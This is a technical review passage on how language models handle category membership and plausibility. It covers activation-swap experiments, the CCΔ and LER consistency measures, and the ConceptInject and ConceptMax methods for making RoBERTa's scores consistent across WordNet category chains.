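A model's answers alone cannot show whether it works out category membership and then uses it to answer. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore used distributed alignment search, a method for finding a part of the network's activations that carries a particular piece of information. The method tests a candidate part by copying its contents from one prompt to another.

Suppose the model is told that birds are daxable, and it answers "Yes" when asked whether robins are daxable and "No" when asked whether orchids are. The researchers run both prompts, copy part of the activations from the robin run into the orchid run, and let the model finish. If that part carries the information "this is a kind of bird", the answer about orchids should change to "Yes".

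The information may be spread across many activations, so the method first rotates them, which re-expresses the same numbers along new axes. If r is the list of activations at one place in the network, the swap is:

new r = Rᵀ [m × (R r from the robin prompt) + (1 − m) × (R r from the orchid prompt)]

R is the rotation and Rᵀ reverses it. The list m has a 1 for each rotated entry to copy and a 0 for each entry to leave alone. Training on 3,000 prompts finds a rotation and a selection of entries that work well. The researchers then measure how often the swap gives the expected answer on new prompts. The swap works best in the network's middle layers, around the last token of the second noun, when the model has processed both nouns.

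Because the method involves training, it might create the effect it is meant to detect. To check this, the researchers trained it to produce the irrelevant words "chart" and "view" instead of "Yes" and "No". Accuracy was always lower with these words, so the method was not just memorising an arbitrary code.

They then tested the swaps on pairs in which similarity and membership disagree (dissimilar members and similar non-members). A part of the network that carried only category membership should do equally well on these pairs. The table compares the results with the taxonomic sensitivity of the models' own answers.

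| Model | Similarity measure | Own answers | Swaps, mixed pairs | Swaps, conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Text-based | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Mistral-7B | Text-based | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | Text-based | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Text-based | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Human-based | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B | Human-based | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
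| Llama-3-8B | Human-based | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Human-based | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

Accuracy fell from 0.80–0.85 to 0.63–0.67 with human-based similarity, but by only three to five points with text-based similarity. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that category membership and similarity are "fundamentally entangled" in the models. They also trained swaps only on pairs where category membership and similarity agree, so that either could explain the answer. These swaps also did substantially worse on conflicting pairs, which suggests that they had relied on similarity.

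The size of the fall clearly depends on what counts as similar, and its cause is also uncertain. On mixed pairs, the swaps were about as accurate as the models' own answers, as one would expect if a swap carries over the model's judgment, including its mistakes. If a model misclassifies bees as birds, copying the relevant activations from a prompt about bees will produce "Yes", which the researchers will count as a failure. Some of the fall may therefore come from models making more mistakes about conflicting pairs. Similarity would still be influencing the category judgment, but the model need not be mixing a clean category signal with a separate similarity signal.

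### Whether graded answers are incoherent

It is tempting to conclude that a model which extends a property to robins more readily than to penguins is incoherent, because both are birds. Whether it is depends on what "birds are daxable" means. If it means that every bird is daxable, probability theory sets a minimum:

P(penguins are daxable | every bird is daxable) ≥ P(penguins are birds)

If a model is certain that penguins are birds, the rule then requires it to be certain that penguins are daxable. When the model is less certain that something belongs to the category, the rule allows a lower score. For example, if it gives a 0.7 chance that a hose is a garden tool, a score of 0.76 for hoses having the property is consistent.

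But people seldom take such sentences to mean every bird. "Birds fly" is true in ordinary English despite penguins, and the prompts about daxable things have the same form. If they also allow exceptions, an unusual bird is more likely to be one, so a lower score for penguins is reasonable, and giving every member the same score would need some justification.

A "Yes" for a non-member is not inconsistent either, because garden tools being daxable does not imply that spears are not. Taxonomic sensitivity nevertheless counts Gemma-2-9B's 0.55 for spears as an error. Saying "Yes" when reasoning from a member to its category is not inconsistent for the same reason. When Rodriguez and colleagues reversed the prompts for category members, asking for example whether birds are daxable given that robins are, the models switched from "Yes" to "No" in only 24% to 49% of pairs. Inferring that a whole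 category has a property because one member does would be a serious mistake in a logical proof, but people also generalise from examples to categories. A differently worded prompt raised Gemma-2-2B's figure from 24% to 55%.

Clear incoherence would look more like the sofa experiment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a probability of 0.6 to "every bird is daxable", 0.7 to "every penguin is daxable" and 0.9 to "every robin is daxable". These answers are graded and coherent. If the model raised the first probability to 0.8 and left the second at 0.7, its answers would be incoherent, because if every bird is daxable, every penguin must be too. The experiments with daxable things cannot reveal this mistake, because the model is given the general statement as a premise and never has to estimate its probability.

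Jönsson and Hampton's participants also made this mistake, so it is not peculiar to machines. The answers are still inconsistent, and a model that closely imitates people would reproduce their errors. How closely the models resemble people is unknown, because Sloman never asked about non-members, for example whether bats share a property of birds. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that in people, category membership may determine whether a property carries over, while similarity determines how strongly.

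### Knowing a category and using it

A model can fail to pass a property down because it doesn't know that something belongs to a category or because it doesn't use that knowledge. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could identify categories from their members. The study gave eight models, including Llama-3.1-70B, lists of specific things in Italian, such as kinds of fir, and took as each model's answer the category name that made the sentence "… are types of …" most probable. The models found the immediate category, such as fir, in 84% to 98% of cases but the broad one, such as plant, in only 38% to 64%, although there were 12 broad categories to choose from and 187 narrow ones. This is weak evidence that the models don't know that firs are plants, because many Italian names contain the narrow category, as *abete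 di Natale* (Christmas fir) does, and sentence probability also depends on how common the category word is.

Direct questions give better results. Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, compared seven text-only models with versions that developers had trained further on images and text. Each model had to confirm, for example, that a cat is an animal, and also reject four wrong categories. Most of the models did well, and in most pairs the two versions did about equally well. The two versions also organised categories almost identically, with a correlation of at least 0.95 between their internal measures of how similar concepts are.

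The models differed when they had to use the category links. Qin and colleagues turned 1,342 pictures into written descriptions and asked yes-or-no questions about them, then replaced the object in each question with each category above it. For example, if the description mentions a dog on a surfboard, the question might be whether there are any mammals in the scene. Again, an answer counted only if the model also answered correctly for four wrong categories, such as fruit, so guessing would succeed about 3% of the time.

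The researchers scored overall accuracy and two stricter measures. Conditional accuracy is the share of correct answers about higher categories when the model was right about the original object. Hierarchical consistency requires every answer about an object to be correct:

consistency = average of (c₀ × c₁ × … × cₖ)

Here c₀ is 1 if the model was right about the dog and 0 if not, and c₁ to cₖ are defined the same way for each category above it. A model that is right about the dog and about canines, mammals and animals, but wrong about vertebrates, scores three out of four for conditional accuracy on that question and zero for consistency.

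In six of the seven pairs, the version trained on images generally did better, even though the test contained only text. The exception was Vicuna and LLaVA-1.5. Most of these models did little better than chance when the researchers left out the description, so they had not simply memorised the answers from the original picture questions. Further analysis of Qwen2.5-7B and its image-trained version suggested that the image-trained version more clearly separates questions with a correct category from questions with a wrong one. A model can evidently classify a dog as a mammal and still answer wrongly when asked whether a scene with a dog contains a mammal.

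It is less clear why training on images would help with text. The image-trained Qwen model did better on categories whose members look alike, such as horses and other equines, but this relationship was weaker and not statistically significant in the text-only version. Qin and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary, and none of their analyses shows cause and effect. Training on images usually also involves a good deal of text, including questions and answers, so practice in answering questions about a scene may explain part of the improvement.

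## Measuring consistency from a specific category to a general one

Qin and colleagues measure consistency by counting each answer as right or wrong. Graded scores seldom have a single right value, but we can still check whether they change in an orderly way as a noun becomes more general. Porada and colleagues proposed two ways to measure this in their 2021 study, which found models inconsistent about people and dentists. Porada describes the experiments again in the thesis, with a few additions.

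### Training on events from Wikipedia

The study reduces each event to a subject, a verb and an object, so "The dentist breathes the helium" becomes *dentist-breathe-helium*. Because this removes tense and articles, the score applies to the event in general rather than to one particular sentence.

Human labels are expensive, and a model trained on them may pick up quirks of the labelled set. Porada therefore trained a scorer on events from English Wikipedia. A parser extracted about 3.3 million examples, covering 538,877 different events. It made some mistakes, such as turning "The woman eats a hot dog" into *woman-eat-dog*. Porada paired each extracted event with a randomly altered version, replacing the subject, the object or both with nouns drawn in proportion to their frequency. For example, *passenger-ride-bus* was paired with *bus-ride-bus*, and *animal-eat-seed* with *animal-eat-area*.

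If f is the score that the model gives an event, between 0 and 1, training tries to minimise:

loss = −sum over all pairs of [log f(attested event) + log(1 − f(perturbed event))]

With natural logarithms, a model that gives the passenger 0.9 and the bus 0.2 has a loss of 0.33 on that pair. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 3.91.

A model that minimised the loss perfectly would give each event the probability that it came from Wikipedia rather than from a random replacement. An event three times as common among the attested events as among the perturbed ones would score 0.75. Rare nouns are about equally rare in both groups, so rarity alone should not lower the score as it lowers sentence probabilities. Reporting bias remains, because the model learns what Wikipedia mentions. Some replacements also produce plausible events, which the model learns to score low.

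### Two sets of human judgments

Wang, Durrett and Erk (2018), in *Modeling Semantic Plausibility by Injecting World Knowledge*, created PEP-3K, a set of plausible and implausible physical events. They gave online workers 150 verbs and 450 nouns for concrete things, and asked for plausible and implausible combinations, including unusual ones. For example, a man can swallow a candy or, less typically, a paintball, but not a desk. They built events from these suggestions, such as the plausible *chef-bake-cookie* and the implausible *marker-fuse-house*, and had five workers judge each one. The final set has 3,062 events, half of them plausible, and all five workers agreed on 90% of them.

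The other set, 20Q, comes from games of Twenty Questions, in which one player asks questions to work out what the other has in mind. Online workers had answered each question with "always", "usually", "sometimes", "rarely" or "never". Porada turned simple questions into events. For example, "Does it lay eggs?", asked about a cat, becomes the event of a cat laying eggs. Events answered "never" count as implausible, and all others, even those answered "rarely", count as plausible. Porada excluded events for which only two of three workers had chosen "never", leaving 5,096 events. Again, half are plausible, such as *whale-breathe-air*, and half are implausible, such as *armrest-breathe-air*.

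Porada kept half of each set for testing and measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random plausible event above a random implausible one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

### From one event to a table of scores

To test consistency, Porada replaced the nouns in each event with more general ones. This requires knowing which sense of each noun is meant, because a river bank and a savings bank belong to different categories. Porada assigned each noun a WordNet sense using a program described in *Adapting BERT for Word Sense Disambiguation with Gloss Selection Objective* (Yap, Koh and Chng, 2020). The program compares a text with the dictionary definition of every possible sense and picks the most relevant one.

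Porada then followed the chain of categories upwards from each sense, taking the shortest chain where WordNet offers several. Using the longest made no significant difference. The test leaves out categories in the top three levels, such as "entity", because they are too broad to be useful. It also leaves out categories whose names do not appear in the training events. Neighbouring categories in the test may therefore be several links apart in WordNet.

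The model scores every combination of a subject category and an object category, so five subject categories and four object categories give a table of 20 scores. Within a row or column, only one noun changes. In one such table, fine-tuned RoBERTa rated a chef knitting clothing as very plausible and a worker knitting a shirt as implausible.

### Concavity Delta and Local Extremum Rate

Porada expects plausibility to rise along a chain until it reaches the most suitable category, and to fall after that. "A bird flies" is more plausible than "a penguin flies", and also more plausible than "an animal flies". Both measures look at every three neighbouring scores a, b and c in a chain. Concavity Delta (CCΔ) is the average amount by which the middle score dips below the midpoint of the other two:

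dip = (a + c)/2 − b if this is positive, and 0 otherwise

CCΔ = sum of the dips ÷ number of threes

Local Extremum Rate (LER) is the share of threes in which the middle score is above both neighbours or below both:

LER = number of threes with b > a and b > c, or b < a and b < c ÷ number of threes

Suppose that a model scores "breathes air" at 0.30 for a dentist, 0.70 for a health professional, 0.40 for a professional and 0.90 for a person. These invented scores contain two threes:

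| Three neighbouring scores | Midpoint of the outer two | Dip | Is the middle score an extremum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.70, 0.40 | 0.35 | 0 | Yes, above both |
| 0.70, 0.40, 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 | Yes, below both |

CCΔ is (0 + 0.40)/2 = 0.20, and LER is 2/2 = 1. Lower values mean greater consistency on both measures, so this model does badly. Other invented sequences show where the measures disagree:

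| Scores from specific to general | CCΔ | LER | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.81, 0.80, 0.81 | 0.005 | 1 | Almost level |
| 0.50, 0.70, 0.60, 0.30 | 0 | 0.5 | Rises to a peak, then falls |
| 0.90, 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.075 | 0 | Falls quickly, then slowly |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0 | Never changes |

LER ignores the size of a change, so tiny changes can produce the worst possible value. Porada noticed this in the real data, where LER was sometimes high for scores that looked reasonably consistent. LER also counts the peak that the rule predicts, so a model that gives its highest score to the bird in the penguin, bird and animal example has an LER of 1 on those three scores. Porada argues that most categories on a chain are not the peak, which holds for long chains but not for short ones.

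CCΔ is stricter than a test of whether scores rise and then fall, because it also penalises scores that fall quickly and then level off, even though they never change direction. It also depends on the scale of the scores, so halving every score would halve CCΔ but leave AUC and LER unchanged. Porada adds that longer chains may have a higher CCΔ because they offer more opportunities for a dip. But CCΔ is an average, so extra opportunities don't raise it by themselves.

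### Results without a taxonomy

Four of the models in the study receive no information from WordNet:

- The n-gram model counts how often the subject and the object each occur with the verb in Wikipedia. Its score is count(subject, verb) × count(verb, object) ÷ count(verb)².
- The GloVe model is a small neural network that receives a fixed list of numbers for each word, based on the words that occur near it in text.
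- Zero-shot RoBERTa has no training on events. It reads a sentence such as "The dentist breathes the helium" with nouns blanked out, and its score is P(object | verb) × P(subject | verb, object).
- Fine-tuned RoBERTa is the scorer trained on attested and perturbed events.

The last two rows of the table are calculations for comparison and do not come from Porada.

| Model | AUC, PEP-3K | AUC, 20Q | CCΔ, PEP-3K | CCΔ, 20Q | LER, PEP-3K | LER, 20Q |
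|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-gram | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GloVe | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Zero-shot RoBERTa | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Random scores | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Same score for every event | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fine-tuning made RoBERTa both more accurate and more consistent, but about half of its scores were still local extremes. Two other models in the study use WordNet, one as extra input and the other to adjust the scores.

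GloVe hardly does better than guessing, yet it has the lowest CCΔ of the four models, possibly because its scores lie close together. A model that gives every event the same score would get a perfect 0 on both measures. The scale of the scores also matters for zero-shot RoBERTa. A product of two word probabilities is normally far smaller than 0.13, so Porada presumably rescaled the scores, and any comparison of CCΔ between models depends on how the scores were rescaled.

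Fine-tuned RoBERTa's AUC is also low, seemingly in large part because it was trained on Wikipedia events. In an earlier experiment on PEP-3K, *Can a Gorilla Ride a Camel?* (Porada, Suleman and Cheung, 2019) found that BERT classified 89% of events correctly after training on labelled events but only 63% after training on Wikipedia events. The labelled training events made the task easier because they contained every word in the test events. *Plausible-Parrots @ MSP2023* (Shen and Zhou, 2024) reports an AUC of 0.79 on PEP-3K for a larger RoBERTa trained on labelled events, although it used a different test split. Neither paper measured consistency along a chain, but the inconsistency that Porada found could come partly from training on Wikipedia events, and a scorer trained on labelled events might be more consistent.

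### What random scores would give

An LER of 0.52 means little without the rate that chance would produce, which Porada does not give. If three scores are independent, come from the same distribution and never tie, all six orders are equally likely. The second score is the highest in two of them and the lowest in two, so the LER expected by chance is 2/3.

The expected CCΔ depends on how widely the scores vary. Suppose they are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the outer two scores have mean m, the average dip over all possible middle scores is m²/2. The average of m² is 7/24, so the expected CCΔ is 7/48, or about 0.15.

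Zero-shot RoBERTa's scores, with LERs of 0.70 and 0.65, therefore vary about as erratically along a chain as random numbers would. Word frequency may explain this, since the score includes the probability of each noun and WordNet's chains mix everyday words with rare ones. The model's AUCs of 0.56 and 0.57 are slightly better than chance on the original events, but its scores don't change in an orderly way as the events become more general.

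Fine-tuned RoBERTa's figures are clearly below 2/3, which suggests that neighbouring scores have something to do with each other. But ties also lower LER, because a score equal to its neighbour is not an extremum. If a model gave random whole-number ratings from 1 to 7, for instance, the expected LER would be:

2 × (0² + 1² + 2² + 3² + 4² + 5² + 6²) ÷ 7³ = 182/343 ≈ 0.53

Porada notes that RoBERTa often gave neighbouring categories similar or identical scores, perhaps because it was ignoring the subject or the object. Some of its apparent consistency may come from such ties. The same is probably true of the n-gram model, since few of the test events occur in the Wikipedia data and many of its scores must be zero.

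### Whether plausibility should rise and then fall

CCΔ assumes a rule that sensible judgments can break, because plausibility does not reliably carry over between a category and its members. Suppose a model scores "gives birth" at 0.02 for a bachelor, 0.02 for a man, 0.90 for an adult and 0.90 for a person. These scores are reasonable, but the score for "man" is 0.44 below the midpoint of its neighbours, so CCΔ is 0.22, which is worse than the 0.15 expected from random scores.

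The property "fits in a shoebox" gives a similar result. If a newborn scores 0.95, a baby 0.90, and a child and a person 0.10 each, CCΔ is 0.20. LER is 0 in both examples, because the scores only rise or only fall. CCΔ penalizes any abrupt change, even when the categories really differ in sex or size.

The rule also assumes that a general noun refers to a typical member of the category. If "an animal flies" meant that at least one animal flies, the scores should never fall from a specific category to a more general one.

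WordNet's technical categories also cause a problem. Between "dog" and "animal" it has "placental", and "The placental wears a collar" sounds odd because of the word rather than the event. People might well rate it below the same sentence about a dog or an animal, so a model that matched human ratings at every level might still do poorly on CCΔ and LER. Nobody knows how people would score on these measures, because PEP-3K and 20Q contain judgments only about the original events.

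CCΔ is still a good way to find suspicious chains for a person to check. When Porada looked at the individual events with the highest CCΔ, the variation in the scores seemed unreasonable. The average CCΔ over a whole set is harder to interpret because it mixes mistakes with legitimate jumps.

### Wrong word senses

Some apparent inconsistency may come from putting a noun in the wrong category. For *dog-cook-turkey*, the sense program took "dog" to mean a contemptible person, so the chain leads from "dog" to "person". An accurate model would give the dog a low score and the person a high one, and the measures would count this jump as inconsistency in the model, although the sense program caused it.

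Such mistakes are probably common. On standard tests with full sentences, versions of the program that Yap and colleagues trained scored 81% to 83% on nouns, compared with 68% for always choosing a noun's most common meaning. A three-word event gives much less context than a full sentence. Even if the program did just as well on these events and its mistakes were independent, it would get both nouns right only about two-thirds of the time.

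Chmura, Dauvet and Sabry (2025), in *Plausibility Vaccine*, counted the senses recorded for the words in PEP-3K and 20Q. In PEP-3K, 62% were the word's most common sense, and 14% were its fourth most common or rarer. In 20Q, the figures were 77% and 6%. Descriptions of simple events involving physical things seldom use a word in a rare sense, so some of the rare senses recorded are probably errors.

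The choice of word adds noise even when the sense is right, because the scorer receives a word for each category and not the category itself. Where WordNet lists several synonyms, Porada picked one at random. WordNet's synonyms for "person" include "mortal" and "soul", so a chain that begins with a dentist breathing air could end with a soul breathing air. A low score for that last statement would not show that the model rates it implausible for a person to breathe air.

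### Newer models

Porada's November 2025 thesis repeats the 2021 experiments with no new models. Porada presents the results as evidence that large language models are fragile, but the RoBERTa results come from the smaller version of a 2019 model. He is more cautious about the measures, writing that they rest on "specific intuitions" about plausibility and capture only one aspect of systematic reasoning.

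Porada also notes that other researchers have since tried larger models, such as GPT-3.5, on both sets, and that these models' accuracy may sometimes exceed agreement between people. But a model can judge every original event correctly and still be inconsistent about the more general versions. Shen and Zhou, as well as Chmura and colleagues, reused one or both of the sets and reported how well their models classified events, but did not test category chains. Nobody appears to have published CCΔ or LER for a model released in 2025 or 2026.

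The closest recent evidence comes from *STRIVE*, in which Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2026) had models write sets of four sentences that differ only in who performs the action. In one set, the person catching a soccer ball with their hands on a soccer field is a goalie, a referee, a hockey player or a ballerina, in order of decreasing plausibility. The researchers also had models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge whether each sentence had the intended degree of plausibility, and compared their verdicts with those of eight psycholinguistics students. On the somewhat implausible sentences, such as the hockey player's, the best model was right only 57% of the time. The students also disagreed most about sentences near the boundary between plausible and implausible, so part of the difficulty lies in the sentences themselves.

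These results suggest that models much newer than RoBERTa still have trouble with fine differences in plausibility. However, goalies and ballerinas are both kinds of people, and neither category contains the other. The study therefore can't show whether GPT-5.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 would accept an event about a person and reject the same event about a dentist.

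## Adding the category chain as input, or taking the highest score along it

Porada and colleagues tried two ways of using WordNet to make RoBERTa's plausibility scores more consistent. ConceptInject gives the model the categories above each noun and lets it learn how to use them. ConceptMax scores the event at every level of generality and keeps the highest score. Only ConceptMax brought the scores closer to human judgments, and it did so by imposing the rule that an event is at least as plausible as any more general version of it, which is sometimes false.

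### Categories as extra input

RoBERTa represents each token as a list of numbers, called a vector, and adds another vector that encodes the token's position in the sentence. ConceptInject adds a token for every category in the chains of the subject and the object. A category token shares the position of its noun, and a further vector encodes its depth in WordNet, counted from the top:

starting vector = token vector + word-position vector + depth vector

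For *dentist-breathe-helium*, the input would look roughly like this, with illustrative depths and without the categories of helium:

| Token | Word position | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| dentist (the word) | 1 | 0 |
| dentist (the category) | 1 | 9 |
| medical practitioner | 1 | 8 |
| health professional | 1 | 7 |
| professional | 1 | 6 |
| person | 1 | 4 |
| breathe | 2 | 0 |
| helium (the word) | 3 | 0 |

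Each category token's vector starts as the average of the vectors for the pieces of its name, and the depth vectors start random. Training adjusts both kinds of vector along with the rest of the network, using the same attested and altered Wikipedia events as before. Training took 12 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 5 hours for RoBERTa alone.

### Onto-LSTM and K-BERT

ConceptInject resembles two earlier systems that had worked well on other tasks. Dasigi, Ammar and colleagues (2017), in *Ontology-Aware Token Embeddings for Prepositional Phrase Attachment*, introduced Onto-LSTM, which decides what a phrase like "with butter" belongs to. In "ate spaghetti with butter" it belongs to the spaghetti, but in "ate spaghetti with chopsticks" the phrase "with chopsticks" belongs to the eating. Onto-LSTM replaces the vector of each word with a weighted sum of the vectors of its WordNet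 categories:

word vector = sum over categories c of P(c | word, context) × vector(c)

The weights depend on how common each sense of the word is and on the neighbouring words, so the system can treat "pool" mainly as a body of water in one sentence and mainly as a game in another, without a separate program to pick the sense first. The system also applies what it learns about a category from one word to other words in that category. "Soapsuds" never occurred in the training examples, but other words from some of its categories did.

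Onto-LSTM chose correctly in 89.7% of 1,951 test cases. The same network with ordinary word vectors was correct in 84.3%, or 84.8% when the vectors were first adjusted to fit WordNet. Onto-LSTM trained on 2,000 sentences was more accurate than the ordinary network trained on all 33,359 examples.

This system differs from ConceptInject in ways that could explain its success. It was trained on labelled answers to a question where categories are obviously relevant, since butter is a food and chopsticks are utensils. The category vectors also replaced the word vector, so the network had to use them. ConceptInject keeps the original word, and RoBERTa has already learned a lot about that word from pretraining.

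*K-BERT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) is closer to ConceptInject in design. It inserts facts from a knowledge graph into the text that BERT reads. In "Tim Cook is visiting Beijing now", it adds "CEO Apple" after "Cook" and "capital China" after "Beijing". The word "is" keeps its original position number, so the insertion doesn't push it away from "Cook". A mask also stops unrelated words from exchanging information directly, so that "China" can affect "Beijing" but not "Apple". Without the mask, K-BERT did worse than plain BERT at choosing answers to legal questions. Porada and colleagues describe no such mask for ConceptInject.

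K-BERT helped most in specialist fields. In finding medical terms in Chinese patient records, adding a graph of medical categories raised the F1 score from 92.5 to 94.2. F1 combines the share of terms found with the share of findings that are correct. K-BERT made no significant difference to judging whether a review was positive, which rarely requires outside knowledge.

But the improvement may not come from the facts. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, repeated the medical experiment and then gave K-BERT facts chosen at random. K-BERT scored 94.0 with the right facts, 93.9 with random ones and 93.8 with random numbers in place of facts. Four other systems gave similar results. Fu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning treats the added material as noise, and that a little noise during training helps as varied examples do. They also report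 that a smaller, cleaner graph built from Wikidata and WordNet categories did better than random facts, which makes it harder to argue that fine-tuning can't use categories at all. A random comparison would be useful for ConceptInject too, for instance giving "dentist" the category chain of "armrest", but Porada and colleagues did not report one.

### Category swaps as training examples

A taxonomy can also supply training examples instead of extra input. In *On the Role of Conceptualization in Commonsense Knowledge Graph Construction*, He, Song and colleagues (2020) used Probase, a large collection of "is a" links extracted from text. They took statements from two graphs of everyday events, replaced a noun with a more general or more specific one, and trained BERT to treat the result as false. In one example, someone has eaten cookies and wants milk. Replacing "milk" with "beverage" keeps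 the statement sensible, but replacing it with "dairy" does not, because dairy includes cheese, which doesn't quench thirst.

The training labels do not reflect that distinction. Every swap, including the one to "beverage", is labeled false unless the graph contains the new statement. He and colleagues acknowledge that some of these labels will be wrong and rely on the model to learn the general pattern anyway. They varied the share of false examples made by category swaps and made the rest by random replacement. The table gives accuracy on ASER, a graph of events extracted from text, where guessing would score 50%.

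| Share of category swaps in training | Accuracy on category swaps | Accuracy on random replacements |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| 50% | 87.2% | 77.8% |
| 75% | 90.0% | 72.5% |
| 87.5% | 91.6% | 66.4% |

Training on swaps made the model better at detecting swaps but worse at detecting random replacements. On the other graph, ATOMIC, a 50% share of swaps improved accuracy on both, but higher shares again lowered accuracy on random replacements.

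The middle column is weak evidence of better judgment about categories, because the test labels come from the same procedure as the training labels. A model that rejected "beverage" would be marked correct. The method could even make the model's judgments less consistent. If the graph recorded that a dentist breathes but not that a person does, training would push the two scores apart.

### The highest score along the chain

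ConceptMax changes how the score is calculated, not the input. It starts from the WordNet senses of the subject and the object, and uses RoBERTa to score every combination of their categories. The highest score becomes the score of the original event. For example, *dentist-breathe-helium* gets its score from *person-breathe-gas* if RoBERTa scores that combination highest. The idea comes from Resnik, who also scored a noun by its highest-scoring class, but calculated the scores from word counts in text.

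Scoring every combination during training would be slow, so Porada and colleagues used the event itself and three randomly chosen combinations. They also replaced the maximum with a soft maximum, which lets every score contribute:

soft maximum = log(e^a₁ + e^a₂ + e^a₃ + e^a₄)

If the four raw scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1, the soft maximum is 2.44. A small increase in the highest score raises the soft maximum by 64% of that increase, compared with only 3% for the lowest score. Training on a real event therefore mostly strengthens the version that already scores best. For an altered event, such as a bus riding a bus, the soft maximum is low only if all four scores are low.

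Porada and colleagues call ConceptMax a post-hoc method, meaning one applied after the model has produced its scores. That describes the maximum, which is taken at test time, but the model was also trained differently, in a procedure that took 24 hours. They did not report results for taking the highest score from the ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa, so any improvement could come from the training, the maximum or both.

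### Results

The table compares the two remedies with fine-tuned RoBERTa on the two sets of human judgments. A higher AUC means closer agreement with people, and lower CCΔ and LER mean smoother changes along the category chain.

| Measure | RoBERTa | ConceptInject | ConceptMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, PEP-3K | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| AUC, 20Q | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| CCΔ, PEP-3K | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
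| CCΔ, 20Q | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| LER, PEP-3K | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0 |
| LER, 20Q | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 |

ConceptInject had almost no effect. ConceptMax raised the AUC by 0.07 on 20Q and by 0.03 on PEP-3K. The test half of PEP-3K contains about 1,530 events, so by a standard formula an AUC near 0.67 has a standard error of about 0.014. The 0.03 gain on PEP-3K is therefore only modest evidence of an improvement. The gain on 20Q is too large to attribute to the choice of test events.

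These figures come from a 2019 model, and no one seems to have published a test of either remedy on a model from 2025 or 2026.

### Why the extra input made little difference

Porada and colleagues suggest that the training task gave ConceptInject no incentive to use the categories in a way that would improve its agreement with people. RoBERTa can usually distinguish a real Wikipedia event from an altered one by the words alone. The loss is then already low, so learning what the category tokens mean would reduce it very little.

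The task also never compares an event with a more general version of itself. Its loss sums a separate term for each event, so a model can do well on *dentist-breathe-air* and badly on *person-breathe-air* without any extra penalty for the disagreement. ConceptInject's input for the dentist includes "person", but nothing requires the two scores to be close. A large drop in LER would therefore have been surprising.

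The category tokens may also have been partly redundant. They start as averages of vectors that RoBERTa already has, and it may have learned in pretraining that dentists are people. If so, it lacked only an incentive to use that link. The word-sense program also supplied some wrong chains, which would have made the categories less reliable during training.

The simplest explanation, that ConceptInject did not use the categories, remains possible even though Porada and colleagues inspected its attention weights and found that it attends to the category chain. Attention is the step in which a network updates each token with information from the others. For every token, it calculates a set of weights that add up to 1 and uses them to mix the contents of the other tokens. A large weight on "person" shows that its contents went into the mix, but they may duplicate what "dentist" already provides,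 or later steps may discard them.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested how well attention weights indicate influence. They trained networks to classify questions and reviews, then removed the sentence with the largest weight and rescaled the other weights. In one type of network, the classification stayed the same in more than 84% of cases on each of four datasets. Still, removing that sentence usually changed the output probabilities more than removing a random one, so the weights carried some information. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that very different weights could produce the same prediction.

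Others think these criticisms go too far. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), a reply titled *Attention is not not Explanation* found that such artificial weights performed less reliably than learned ones. In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that the formal case against attention contains errors, and that the effective part of attention does have a causal role in the output. But they first have to isolate that part, so their argument doesn't justify reading influence directly from the raw weights, which are all that Porada and colleagues inspected.

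A direct test would change the category tokens and measure how far the scores move. Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, did something similar with the words in PEP-3K and 20Q. They added noise to part of an event, such as its subject, then restored the activations at one place in GPT-2 and recorded how much of the correct answer's probability returned:

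indirect effect = P(correct, with noise and one place restored) − P(correct, with noise)

Models fine-tuned on plausibility showed clear effects at particular layers for the subject, the verb and the object, while models without that fine-tuning, which did poorly at the task, showed no pattern. Applying the method to ConceptInject would show whether restoring "person" changes the judgment about a dentist. Until someone does that, we know that adding categories ConceptInject's way, with this training, did not help, but we don't know whether the model used them.

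### Why the scores can't rise with generality

ConceptMax's LER of 0 follows from its definition. Let r be RoBERTa's score for an event, and let A(s) be the set containing the noun s and every category above it in its chain. For a subject s, a verb v and an object o, ConceptMax gives:

f(s, v, o) = the highest r(s′, v, o′) for any s′ in A(s) and o′ in A(o)

The reasoning is the same as for Resnik's formula. If t is a category above s, as "person" is above "dentist", then A(s) includes everything in A(t), and adding more scores to a set can't lower its maximum. Therefore:

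f(s, v, o) ≥ f(t, v, o)

The same argument applies to the object. ConceptMax's scores can only stay level or fall along any chain from specific to general. If a, b and c are three neighbouring scores, then a ≥ b ≥ c, so b can't be above both of the others or below both. LER must therefore be 0 whatever scores RoBERTa gives, even random ones.

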